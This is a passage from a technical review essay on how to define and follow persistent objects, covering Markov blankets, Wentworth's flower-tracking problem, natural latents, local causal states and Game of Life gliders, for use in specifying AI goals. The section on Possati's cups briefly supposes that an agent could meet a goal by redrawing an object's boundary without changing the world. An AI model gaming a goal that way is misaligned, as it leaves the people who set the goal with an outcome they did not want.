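Ignoring an object's mechanism suits some goals but not others. Someone who wants a house kept warm shouldn't care which thermostat does it, but someone who wants a particular patient to survive would not accept a replica that behaved identically at its surface. A boundary type can't distinguish the patient from the replica. Like local causal states, it also identifies only a kind of object, so it can't distinguish two flames of the same type on separate fuses.

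### Does the blanket belong to the world or the model?

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, is the main philosophical criticism of using Markov blankets to define things. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that researchers have moved from the first to the second without stating the extra assumptions required.

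One assumption is that someone has already chosen the variables inside the blanket. Friston, for example, simulated a "primordial soup" of particles and defined the eight most densely connected ones as the inside before finding the blanket around them. He counted only electrochemical influences as connections, although the particles also exerted physical forces on one another.

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show how a blanket can differ from the boundary of an organism. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the spinal neurons that move the leg. If the brain's command is the inside, the hammer belongs to its blanket because both cause the same effect, even though the hammer is not part of the patient. Adding the tendon to the model as a step between the hammer and the neurons would remove the hammer from the blanket. The blanket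 therefore depends on how finely the investigator describes the chain of causes.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and one changing over time, and that researchers can treat blankets simply as useful models. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) takes a middle position, arguing that a model can describe a real boundary more closely if it includes more of the boundary's distinctive features, such as a cell's continual production of its own membrane. Under either view, researchers still have to choose which model to use.

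The mathematics is also disputed. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that a system can satisfy either of two blanket conditions in the literature without satisfying the other. It also rejected Friston's argument that the inside of a blanket must encode beliefs about the environment.

*One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) defended the principle against Raja and colleagues by citing a proof that almost all systems with enough dimensions have blankets in a weaker sense. These weaker blankets can leak, and a "blanket index" measures how far they fall short of a perfect one. The proof helps answer the objection that some systems have no blanket, but it makes it even less plausible that blankets can distinguish objects from everything else.

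Beck and Ramstead accept that blankets alone aren't enough, and claim that their experiments resolve the dispute about flames. The fuse example refutes the claim that no blanket-based model can represent a flame, but it doesn't resolve Bruineberg and colleagues' objection, because the chosen boundary depends on the measurements, the linear model and the numbers of variables and roles. Beck and Ramstead themselves say that their labels have no special metaphysical status and are justified by their usefulness.

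### Agents and cups

Friston's simulation started with a chosen inside, but software for unsupervised agent discovery tries to work without one. It takes a table of unlabelled measurements over time, discards variables that hardly change, and clusters the rest by how much information they share. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak of information between inside and outside. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer clusters. Finally, it sorts each cluster's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

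In trials with simple simulated agents, the software merged agents that shared resources or interacted, because they were no longer independent. It also treated several agents as one if they always did the same thing, as solar panels in the same sunlight might. It needed many samples and often misclassified variables that seldom changed. Each cluster is a fixed set of variables, so the software couldn't follow a flame or a glider unless another method first converted the measurements into variables that moved with the object.

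*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extended Beck and Ramstead's algorithm by adding a penalty for boundaries that fail to meet a designer's requirements. One simulation used data from a double-walled cup divided into 30 points, with an outer temperature of about 31°C. With the requirements for a travel mug, including a cool outer surface, the boundary usually had 21 points. With the same data but the requirements for an espresso cup, including an outer temperature of 40 to 55°C, the boundary had three.

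Possati presents the simulations as an illustration of the theory, not a validation. They also don't test moving boundaries, because the program assigns each point according to its average measurements over time. But they raise a problem for using such a method to specify a goal. If what an agent wants helps determine where the object's boundary lies, the agent could satisfy the goal by redrawing the boundary without changing the world.

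### Identifying an object by its topology

Xin Li, in *Persistent Homology as a Theory of Emergent Structure*, proposes identifying a lasting structure by its topology, meaning features such as separate pieces, loops and enclosed spaces. For example, suppose 12 particles are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and we join any two within a distance r of each other and fill in every triangle whose three corners are joined. As r increases, neighbouring particles join into a loop at about 0.52, and triangles fill the loop in at about 1.73. If new particles replace all 12 in roughly the same positions, a similar loop appears over a similar range of r, so the feature doesn't depend on which particles form it.

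The mathematical definition is H_p = ker ∂_p / im ∂_{p+1}, with p = 1 for loops. The operator ∂₁ takes a path to its endpoints, so ker ∂₁ contains the closed paths, which have no endpoints. The operator ∂₂ takes a filled patch to its edge, so im ∂₂ contains the closed paths that surround only filled patches. Dividing ker ∂₁ by im ∂₂ leaves the loops that enclose a hole. Li defines an emergent feature as one that survives across a range of scales, such as the range of r above, and gives the example of a vortex that lasts while the fluid in it changes.

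Li accepts that the result depends on the chosen elements, connections and range of scales, and regards this as a strength because it makes those choices explicit. The paper contains proofs and predictions but no experiments.

Survival across scales is also different from survival over time. The definition requires each network of connections to contain the one before it, as happens when r increases. Networks from successive snapshots of a moving object usually aren't nested this way, so following a vortex would require an additional rule for matching the loop in one snapshot with the loop in the next. The flame on a fuse has no loop. It is a single connected piece, like an unburnt stretch of fuse, so topology alone would not distinguish the two.

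## A flower in a simulated garden: following one object by the information it carries

Local causal states and boundary types identify kinds of object, so neither can be used to distinguish two identical flames, but many goals concern one particular object. In *Pointing to a Flower* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described a task in which a program must track one such object. The program receives a simulation of a garden that includes every molecule, and a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. At any later time, the program must be able to put a box around that flower, draw it without the background, and list the particles inside it, all without further help.

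The flower exchanges most of its molecules with its surroundings. It also moves, grows, blooms and wilts, and other flowers may look just like it. The program may return an error once the flower has rotted away.

Wentworth rejects six simple definitions of the flower:

| Definition of the flower | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | The flower exchanges most of its molecules |
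| Whatever is inside the original boundary | The flower can move |
| Whatever looks like the original contents | The flower blooms and wilts, and its neighbours may look the same |
| An instance of a pattern that recurs in the data | There may be no other flowers |
| A dense region connected through spacetime to the original one | Someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water |
| Membranes containing DNA that matches the original, and anything within a few microns of them | Expansion microscopy enlarges the flower and bursts its cells, but it is still the same flower |

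Like the persistence condition for coherent structures, the fifth definition follows an unbroken track through spacetime. Another problem with the sixth is that it doesn't work for nonliving objects or for plants that are clones of each other.

### The smallest summary

Wentworth's own proposal divides the low-level variables into X, those inside the boundary; Y, those far away; and Z, the noisy ones in between. The noise in Z removes most of the information about X before it reaches Y. The remaining information forms a summary, f(X). Given f(X), the other details of X provide no further information about Y. A Markov blanket similarly separates inside from outside, but it is a set of variables at the boundary, whereas f(X) is a summary of the variables inside.

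The boundary extends through time as well as space, so X includes the contents of the boundary at every moment. The user sets the boundary only at the start, and the program has to choose the rest of it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a distant observer could learn 100 bits about the flower from its shape and colour, and that the arrangement of its cells and veins takes another 10,000 bits to describe and stays the same all week. If the boundary follows the flower, the arrangement stays hidden inside and f(X) needs about 100 bits. If the boundary stays put, and the flower is inside it on Monday but far away on Tuesday, Monday's arrangement predicts Tuesday's arrangement, which is now in Y, so f(X) needs about 10,100 bits. If the boundary loses half the flower, f(X) needs roughly half the extra bits.

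The same reasoning rules out a boundary that expands on Tuesday to include a neighbouring flower. The neighbour was outside the boundary on Monday, so the summary would also have to include that flower's inner arrangement.

Wentworth therefore defines the flower by a boundary for which f(X) is locally minimal, meaning smaller than for slightly different boundaries with the same starting position. The definition handles the counterexamples because it relies on lasting inner structure. New molecules take up the old arrangement, a similar-looking neighbour has different veins, and water hides the inner details at least as well as air. Expansion microscopy preserves the arrangement, which is why biologists find it useful. A person can apply the concept without knowing the arrangement if they believe that one exists and lasts.

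### Determinism, leaks and copies

The argument needs some uncertainty, since a summary can't reduce the uncertainty of an observer who already knows everything. The uncertainty could come from quantum noise, random starting conditions or an observer's ignorance. Wentworth did not find this fully satisfying, because a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule in a deterministic world should still be able to use the concept of a flower. He therefore also requires the summary to predict what would happen to distant variables if someone intervened, either inside the boundary or far away. This would add the interventionist sense of "causal" that local causal states lack, but Wentworth calls part of his case for the requirement "very hand-wavy".

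Information can also leak out of the flower, since microwaves that pass through it could carry details of its inner structure well beyond any nearby boundary. Wentworth replies that the boundary selects variables and need not be a surface in space, so the program can count the microwaves as nearby. When the microwaves hit other molecules, noise soon destroys the details, unless someone has set up an instrument to record them.

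That exception can make the criterion fail. Suppose a botanist scans the flower cell by cell and stores the scan on a disk in a shed. The summary then has to include the 10,000 bits, because they are far away even if the boundary follows the flower perfectly. A boundary that lost the flower would add nothing more to the summary, so the criterion no longer distinguishes a good boundary from a bad one. It works again only if the boundary also encloses the scan, which makes the disk part of "the flower". An agent trying to preserve that object might reasonably try to preserve the disk too.

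A contrived boundary might do better than the natural one by following every particle that has ever interacted with the flower. Wentworth would prevent this by adding the complexity of the boundary to the size of the summary and minimizing the total. But the complexity of a boundary depends on the language used to describe it, and he doesn't specify which language to use.

### Petals, air and ships

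A commenter asked how the program would know that the user meant the whole flower and not a petal, which is also an object. Wentworth replied that a boundary around a petal is probably another local minimum, but it doesn't match the one the user drew. The commenter also gave the example of "this cubic metre of air". Five minutes later, the phrase could refer to the same place, the same molecules, or the region the wind has carried them to. No boundary stands out as the minimum, which fits the lack of a settled answer among people.

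Wentworth concludes that the user's boundary needn't be perfect, because the program can move it to the nearest minimum. Another example from the discussion makes this doubtful. Wentworth accepts that a flower minus one particular cell, though an odd object, is well defined and could be tracked. If every such near-copy has its own minimum, a boundary that accidentally leaves out a thousand cells may settle on the flower without those cells.

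If workers replace the planks of the Ship of Theseus one at a time, its structure carries over and it remains the same ship. If someone then builds a second ship from the old planks, Wentworth says there are several acceptable boundaries, and the choice depends on which distant variables matter. Someone interested in the exact positions of the nails might choose differently from someone interested in the wood. A bacterium that divides in two is a similar case. If a goal referred to one individual, the method would not settle which object it meant in such cases, where the stakes could be highest.

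The method also depends mostly on hidden detail, and some objects have very little. A glider has only 16 forms, four shapes in each of four directions. A boundary that lost the glider would add at most 4 bits to the summary, plus any information given by the glider's position.

### The test on a wave

Simulating a flower molecule by molecule takes far too much computation, so Wentworth suggested testing the idea on a wave. A wave moves, changes shape and passes through new material, and there may be other waves like it nearby. Wentworth reports no such test in the post, and his later paper on the underlying theory contains no simulations.

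The outcome would probably depend on the material. Suppose a pulse travels along a rope, and its shape takes 20 bits to describe. A boundary that follows the pulse leaves behind the stretch of rope it enclosed at the start. On a plain rope, this adds almost nothing to the summary. But if that stretch has a random pattern of coloured marks that takes 100 bits to describe, the summary has to include the pattern, because the marks are inside the boundary at the start and far away later. A boundary that stays with the rope loses only the 20 bits of the pulse's shape, so its summary is smaller.

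In air or water, molecular motion soon erases the details of the material a wave has passed through, so the criterion should favour the wave. On the marked rope, it would favour the rope, even if the user meant to point to the wave. A single successful test in water would therefore provide little evidence about how the criterion handles waves in materials whose details persist.

### Natural latents

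Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea of a summary a more exact form. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. For two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

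Mediation requires Λ to contain everything the two observations share, and redundancy prevents it from containing anything else. For example, let a, b and c be the results of three fair coin tosses, X₁ the pair (a, b), and X₂ the pair (a, c).

| Candidate for Λ | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes |
| the pair (a, b) | yes | no, because X₂ doesn't reveal b |
| b | no, because X₁ and X₂ still share a | no |
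| a constant | no | yes |

Only coin a, or a relabelling of it, is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity.

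A lasting object can supply such a quantity. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which, after a certain time, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same and the rest has been thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. The flower's vein pattern would be such a latent between Monday's flower and Tuesday's.

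### Translating between two models

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent that satisfies mediation, but the latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

In the exact case, both halves of the proof are short. Suppose Alice's latent is natural. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Alice's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, so given Bob's latent, it is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

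For the other half, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where either side is almost equally likely to come up more often. The theorem limits the remaining uncertainty for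 someone who knows only the bias to twice as much, or about 0.12 bits.

The winning side isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Even though heads wins in both cases, a first batch with 900 heads predicts a very different second batch from one with 510. But the winning side is redundant, and any mediator must determine any redundant variable.

These guarantees are attractive for specifying goals because, if a person's concept is a natural latent, any model that makes the same predictions and explains the shared information must contain the concept in some form, even after the model's basic vocabulary changes. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the two parties still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

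An earlier version of the theory allowed latents with some randomness of their own, but its guarantees for them were weaker. The authors thought they had proved that whenever such a latent exists approximately, one of the cleaner kind defined above does too. An update to the forum version, also titled *Natural Latents*, withdraws the proof because of a fatal flaw and describes the problem as still open. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof, but it may apply to fewer systems than the authors had hoped.

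### Who divides up the observations?

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. In the three-coin example, changing the division changes the natural latent. The two observations contain four values: a, b, a second copy of a, and c. If we regroup the same values so that X₁ contains both copies of a and X₂ contains b and c, then X₁ and X₂ are independent and the natural latent becomes a constant.

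For a moving object, most of the difficulty is in choosing how to divide the system into variables. Let X₁ be a small patch of a Game of Life board now, and let X₂ be the same patch 40 steps later. A glider in the patch now will have moved ten cells diagonally by then, so the two observations may have nothing in common. If X₂ is instead the patch ten cells along that diagonal, both observations contain the glider, and its shape and direction can be a natural latent between them. But choosing that patch requires knowing where the glider went.

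Thane Ruthenis makes a broader version of this objection in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), using a glider as the main example. No fixed set of cells can represent the moving glider, so Ruthenis tried treating it as a variable defined over the whole grid, but found that this quickly became unwieldy.

Methods for learning structure usually assume that the structure is fixed and that the data contain many samples of it. A moving object breaks these assumptions because, as Ruthenis puts it, "the structure itself gets resampled". The function that converts low-level variables into the object is different each time, so there may be only one sample to learn it from.

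One object can be attached to different low-level variables, as when a dog gains and loses cells. The same variables can also be attached to different objects, as when the front page of a newspaper describes a flood one day and an election the next. Ruthenis's most extreme case is a human mind that moves from neurons to a computer and is then sent to another star as a beam of light. If we fix one map from low-level variables to the mind, the mind may be a natural latent. Without that map, infinitely many low-level arrangements could implement the mind.

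### A prior over structures

Ruthenis proposes treating the map as uncertain and giving it a probability distribution. With unlimited computing power, one could work out which abstractions tend to occur together in worlds that are simple to describe. Seeing a spiral galaxy would then raise the probability of stars at a lower level, and seeing a dog would raise the probability of an owner nearby and of the same dog a moment later. An observer could use these probabilities to decide which transformations of new data to try first, and continue until a familiar object appeared. Ruthenis calls this ability "truesight".

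Convolutional networks for image recognition already have a simple form of it. They apply the same detector at every position in an image, so they can recognise a dog that has shifted to the left. A list of shifts is also enough for a glider. Nothing in the Game of Life can travel more than one cell per step, so in four steps a pattern can shift by at most four cells in each direction. That leaves 81 shifts to try, one of which lines the glider up with its earlier self. There is no comparable list for a mind that moves from neurons to a computer. Some function can turn almost anything into anything else, so identifying the mind after the move would depend almost entirely on the prior.

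The proposal is still far from a method. In the accompanying *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis places it at the "pre-formalization stage" and points out a circularity. Learning an abstraction takes many samples of it, but collecting those samples requires recognising the abstraction in different forms, which requires having already learned it. Ruthenis treats this as a separate problem, for which there are only preliminary ideas.

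Two replies to the post on shifting structures suggest ways to avoid such a broad search. The first is to add variables that control the relationships between other variables. For example, a glider's position determines which cells to examine for its shape. More formally, a variable Y selects the network of dependencies among the others. As Y changes, one network fits the data less well and another fits better, and the fit can change smoothly if Y is continuous. This describes a glider naturally once its position is known. But Ruthenis had already tried variables that switch between parts of the world and found them unwieldy too.

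The second reply proposes starting with conspicuous cells. If a lone glider crosses an empty board for 1,000 steps, the cells that changed form its trail, and further analysis could narrow the trail down to the glider. This should work well on an empty board, but on a crowded one nearly every cell may change, and the commenter only sketches how to handle that case.

Local causal states already handle the simplest version of the objection, since a glider's labels move with it and nobody has to find the right shift. Like a convolutional network, the method can do this because it assumes that the same rules hold everywhere. It doesn't help with the newspaper or the mind, because their changes aren't shifts.

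### Natural latents and causal states

The two theories seem close enough that some researchers have suggested natural latents generalize causal states. Both are used to find the smallest variable that makes parts of a system independent. We can make the suggestion exact when X₁ is a process's past and X₂ is its future.

The causal state always satisfies mediation, since the past adds nothing to a forecast that already uses it. If a natural latent exists, it must be a function of the causal state, because any mediator determines any redundant variable. The causal state is also a function of the natural latent, because the natural latent is a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full past does, and the causal state is the minimal such summary. Since each is a function of the other, they are the same variable up to relabeling.

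But a natural latent may not exist. The causal state is a function of the past by definition, whereas redundancy also requires an observer to be able to work it out from the future alone. The two small processes from the beginning show the difference:

| Process | Information in the causal state | Shared by past and future | Is the causal state natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Process | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | yes |
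| Golden Mean Process | 0.918 bits | 0.252 bits | no |

In the Even Process, whose runs of 1s always have even length, someone who sees only the future can count the 1s before the next 0. An even count means the process is now in state A, and an odd count means state B. In the Golden Mean Process, a future that begins with 1 must start from A, but one that begins with 0 could start from either state. The future therefore leaves about two-thirds of a bit of uncertainty about the causal state. No other variable does better, because any quantity that the past and future both determine exactly is a constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between them.

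The same argument applies to a past and a future lightcone. In Rule 18's background, a local causal state shows whether a cell belongs to the fixed or the free set. Any 1 in the future lightcone also reveals this, so when the lightcones are deep, the state is very nearly a natural latent. When a forecast depends on details that can't be recovered from the future lightcone, the local causal state still exists but a natural latent does not. Natural latents therefore exist in fewer cases than local causal states, but they provide a stronger guarantee.

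The suggestion also has a version for many variables. It puts two complete configurations in the same group if, for every variable, the values of the others give the same prediction, and it uses the group as the latent. An early form tried to exclude latents with noise of their own by requiring the latent to have as much entropy as all the observations combined. That would rule out even coin a, which has one bit of entropy when the observations have three. The corrected version requires instead that the observations determine the latent. The grouping still doesn't always produce a natural latent. If the distribution is irregular enough, almost every configuration ends up in a group of its own, and the remaining variables no longer determine the group when one is missing.

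### Do local causal states form a Markov field?

A stronger link would come from Shalizi's 2003 conjecture that local causal states form a Markov field in spacetime, meaning that each state is independent of all the others given its immediate neighbours. If this is true, one could hope to describe the whole field of labels by local interactions between them, as physicists describe a magnet by the interactions between neighbouring spins.

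Shalizi proved part of this. The parents of a local causal state are the states one step earlier at the same point and its neighbours. Given its parents, the state is independent of all other earlier states in its past lightcone. He then argued that a patch should be independent of everything else at the same time or earlier, given both its parents and its simultaneous neighbours, but called this argument "not really rigorous". The supporting evidence was that a number of systems on regular grids all had the property.

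Two years later, Shalizi and colleagues listed the property among the established advantages of lightcones without giving a proof, so someone who reads only the later paper could easily mistake the conjecture for a theorem.

Critics in the discussion of natural latents found two gaps. First, the proven result covers only states in the past lightcone, but treating the states as a network of causes and effects requires each state to be independent of everything it can't influence, including its simultaneous neighbours. Second, the informal argument leaves out later times. In a spacetime Markov field, a point's neighbours include its immediate successors, and the independence has to cover the more distant future as well as the past. The conjecture also doesn't specify exactly which points count as neighbours.

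Even with a proof, we might not get the description by local interactions. The standard theorem for deriving it, the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. Local causal states often violate this assumption. In Rule 54's background, a cell labelled A always has a B on its right, so most combinations of labels never occur. Exact natural latents have the same difficulty, because when two observations must agree on a value, any combination in which they differ has zero probability.

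## A glider in the Game of Life: from known rules to two sensors

The difficulty of defining a glider depends partly on what the observer knows. An observer who knows the rules and sees the whole board can calculate how likely any arrangement of cells is and how it will change. One who sees only two cells has to infer from their signals whether anything travels between them. Researchers have studied both situations, and their definitions sometimes differ on what counts as a glider.

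### Patterns whose parts make one another more probable

*Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2016) is about how to represent agents inside a system whose rules are known. Its example is a complete simulation of the biosphere, and it sets three requirements for any method of picking out the organisms in it. Two of them, metabolism and motility, involve the familiar problem of a changing substrate, since the method has to follow a bacterium that replaces its particles and moves from place to place. The third, counterfactual variation, requires the method to handle other histories that could have happened. If the simulation had started slightly differently, or an animal had gone left instead of right, the organisms would occupy different variables, and a variable that now belongs to a bacterium might belong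 to no organism.

Counterfactual variation rules out some methods that can handle metabolism and motility. For example, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed a method that selects which variables belong to an individual at each time step, so it can follow an individual that moves. But it selects them by averaging over every possible history, so at any given step it picks the same variables in every history.

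Biehl and colleagues instead treat an object's whole life as a single pattern in spacetime, meaning a set of cells at particular times with particular values. They split the pattern x into parts x₁ to x_k and calculate

log [ p(x) / (p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(x_k)) ]

Each p is a probability over all possible starting conditions. The score is positive if the whole pattern occurs more often than it would if its parts were independent. A pattern is integrated if the score is positive for every way of splitting it. When there are only two parts, a positive score means each makes the other more probable. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, measures how integrated a pattern is by its smallest score over all the splits.

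Rule 240 is a simple example. Every cell copies its left-hand neighbour, so a 1 moves one cell to the right at each step. Suppose fair coin tosses set the starting row, and consider three patterns made up entirely of 1s, scored in bits:

| Pattern | Score when split into single cells | Smallest score over all splits |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1, 2 and 3 at steps 0, 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cell 1 at steps 0, 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
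| Cells 1, 2 and 3 at steps 0, 1 and 2, and cell 9 at step 0 | 2 | 0 |

The top pattern follows a moving 1. Its probability is 1/2, because its first cell determines the other two, whereas three independent cells would all be 1 with probability 1/8. The middle pattern stays in one place, where three different coin tosses arrive in turn, so its cells are independent. The bottom pattern adds a cell unrelated to the moving 1. Splitting off that cell gives a score of 0, so the pattern isn't integrated, but splitting the pattern into single cells doesn't show this.

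In this example, a moving 0 gets the same score as a moving 1, so integration doesn't distinguish an object from its background. A track two steps long also has the same smallest score as one a hundred steps long, so the score doesn't determine when the object begins or ends.

### The test on a small board

Biehl and colleagues tried the measure on a four-by-four Game of Life board that wraps around at the edges. They treated all 65,536 starting boards as equally likely and examined steps 8, 9 and 10. Because there are so many possible splits, they scored only the split into single cells. A positive score for that split is necessary for integration but not sufficient, as the extra cell in Rule 240 shows.

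When the pattern was the whole board over three steps, a blank board scored 4.9 and the highest-scoring history scored 85.4. Biehl and colleagues point out that counting live cells would also separate the two, although their measure does so without anyone specifying which colour of cell to count.

They then took one history with a moving shape and looked for the best pattern with exactly 14 cells at each step. The best scored 54.4 and the worst 32.5. The cells in the best pattern changed from step to step. When they moved the starting board down by one cell, the original choice of cells scored 39.8, while the same choice moved down by one cell scored 54.4 again.

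Biehl and colleagues take these results as a sign that the measure can meet all three requirements, but the evidence is thin. Finding a pattern with 14 of the 16 cells only means choosing which two to leave out. The return to 54.4 was also certain in advance, because the board has no edges and all starting boards are equally likely, so moving everything by one cell can't change any probability. The drop to 39.8 is the informative result, because it shows that the best cells in one history aren't the best in another.

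Biehl and colleagues had hoped to recover familiar objects such as the blinker, a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. But every cell on their small board is close to every other, and larger boards quickly require too much computation, since a ten-by-ten board has more than 10³⁰ states. They call their results inconclusive for the structures that matter to agents.

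### A glider as a process that maintains itself

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer (2014) asks what keeps a glider in existence. He borrows the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living system as a network of processes that produces the components the network needs to keep running. In a glider, the components are the states of cells, and the processes are the updates that turn one set of states into the next.

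The glider's five live cells produce the right successors only if the cells around them are dead, so Beer counts 17 dead cells as part of the glider, as a kind of boundary. Each of the glider's 16 configurations is a "wedge" or a "rocket", points in one of four directions, and is left-handed or right-handed.

Another 24 cells immediately surround these 22. Beer tested every one of the 16,777,216 ways to fill them, for each form of the glider:

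| Form | Arrangements it survives | Share of all arrangements | Arrangements that have no effect on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 72,440 | 0.43% | 8,320 |
| Rocket | 22,496 | 0.13% | 15,456 |

In the remaining survivable cases, the glider turns into a different configuration from the one it would have reached undisturbed. Of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives, 43,008 reverse its direction of travel. On an otherwise empty board, only 4,458 of the 72,440 still leave a glider after a second step, and 2,241 leave one after more than ten.

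A glider that has been turned around no longer follows its old path, so Beer needs a rule for deciding whether it is still the same glider. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (Beer, 2020) counts a glider as the same one from one step to the next if the later glider lies entirely within the earlier one's lightcone. This resembles Rupe and Crutchfield's condition for a persistent structure, but uses a specific list of configurations instead of a departure from a domain. Under this rule, a glider that appears to have been turned may count as a new one. Game of Life enthusiasts have built devices that change a glider's direction, but in every case Beer examined, the device destroyed the original glider and made another several steps later.

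Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul wrote out the whole network in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024). Each process takes the states of a cell and its neighbours and creates a live cell, removes one, or keeps the cell as it is. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links, where a link means that the product of one process helps to trigger another. All but 32 processes feed back into the network, and those 32 concern cells that the glider sheds as it moves. The links were enough to reconstruct how the cells fit together in space, and from that to derive the 16 configurations and every disturbance a glider can survive.

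Whether a glider survives the next step also depends on the 32 cells beyond its immediate surroundings. Of all the ways to fill this larger region that have a glider at the centre, only about one in 790 lets the glider survive.

Unlike local causal states, Beer's analysis shows what happens when someone changes the cells around a glider, which an agent trying to protect one would need to know. But Beer started with a known rule and a known object. The analysis explains why a glider persists but doesn't provide a way to find unfamiliar objects on a board.

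### Which glider is which?

In *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, Biehl explains why no function can take the state of the whole board and return the state of "the glider". A board might contain one glider at the top left and another further along its path, in exactly the position and shape that the top-left glider will reach in 17 steps. An observer who has just started to follow a glider from the top left should point to the one still there, while an observer who started 17 steps ago should point to the other. Both are looking at the same board, so which glider each of them means depends on history as well as the board's present state.

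In *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, Biehl and Virgo (2026) propose describing the history as a chemist would, with molecules and reactions. An observer chooses the places where an object can occur, the test for which objects are present at each place, and the list of reactions that can turn one set of objects into the next. For gliders, a place is a combination of position, direction and handedness, and the objects are wedges and rockets. At every step, the reactions must account for all the gliders before and after it.

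Two kinds of reaction are always enough to do this, one that destroys a glider and one that creates a glider. But then nothing connects the glider that vanished with the one that appeared next to it. Biehl and Virgo therefore add a "movement" reaction, which applies when a new glider lies in the lightcone of an old one. One movement replaces a destruction and a creation, and their criterion is that the observer use as few reactions as possible. The description is unambiguous if there is always exactly one way to do so.

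Gliders pass this test because two of them never fit into the lightcone of a third, so there is never a choice about which one moved where. Biehl and Virgo say this is easy to confirm by trying it but give no proof. Single live cells fail because any of the three live neighbours that bring a dead cell to life could be the one that "moved" there. Biehl and Virgo speculate that people see gliders, but not live cells, as moving objects because only the gliders' movements are unambiguous.

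The criterion also fails if the observer records only how many gliders of each form there are. Suppose the board has one wedge and one rocket both before and after a step. Either both gliders changed form or neither did, and each description uses two reactions. The observer must track positions to tell which glider became which.

Biehl and Virgo's printed formula for choosing the reactions has a mistake. It adds a destruction for every place in an old glider's lightcone that doesn't contain a glider at the next step, so a glider that simply moves would also be counted as destroyed several times. The sentence after the formula gives the correct rule, which is to add one destruction only if the whole lightcone contains no glider.

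Other problems are harder to fix. The scheme that works for gliders counts each block eight times, because a block, a stationary square of four live cells, looks the same in every direction and in a mirror. Biehl and Virgo leave this open, and they treat only finite boards. The observer also has to supply the shapes. The framework then tests whether a proposed set of shapes can be used to describe one object moving or, in future work, splitting and merging.

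### Two sensors and a learned model

All of this assumes an observer who can see the board. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes scientists who don't know the rules and can read only two cells. ARC, which researches theoretical methods for aligning AI, uses the example to ask how people could identify something inside a model's workings when they have seen only its effects.

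Sensors A and B lie on a diagonal, 25 cells apart. A glider moves one cell along the diagonal every four steps, so it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. In ARC's illustrative numbers, each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would follow 100 steps later on 0.0001 per cent of steps. The scientists find that this happens on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that an object travels from A to B and name it a "glider", without knowing what it looks like.

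They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. ARC supposes that the trained model fills a large grid at random, with 10 per cent of the cells live, runs the Game of Life for 1,000 steps, and outputs the readings the two sensors would have produced. The task is to find the gliders in this model.

The supposition makes the task much easier because it means the model contains the real grid and rules. A model without them could still reproduce the excess of paired signals by making A fire at random on 0.1 per cent of steps and, after each firing, making B fire 100 steps later with a probability of 10 per cent. That model would contain no glider, and ARC's method would find a timer because it looks for whatever in the model produces the correlation.

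### Explaining the correlation

ARC looks for a "heuristic argument", a chain of estimates that treats quantities as independent until there is a specific reason not to. The simplest such argument treats every cell as independent at every step. If 10 per cent of cells are live at the start, about 5 per cent are live after one step. Assuming independence again gives 0.75 per cent after two steps, and soon afterwards almost no cells are live. This argument predicts no correlation between the sensors.

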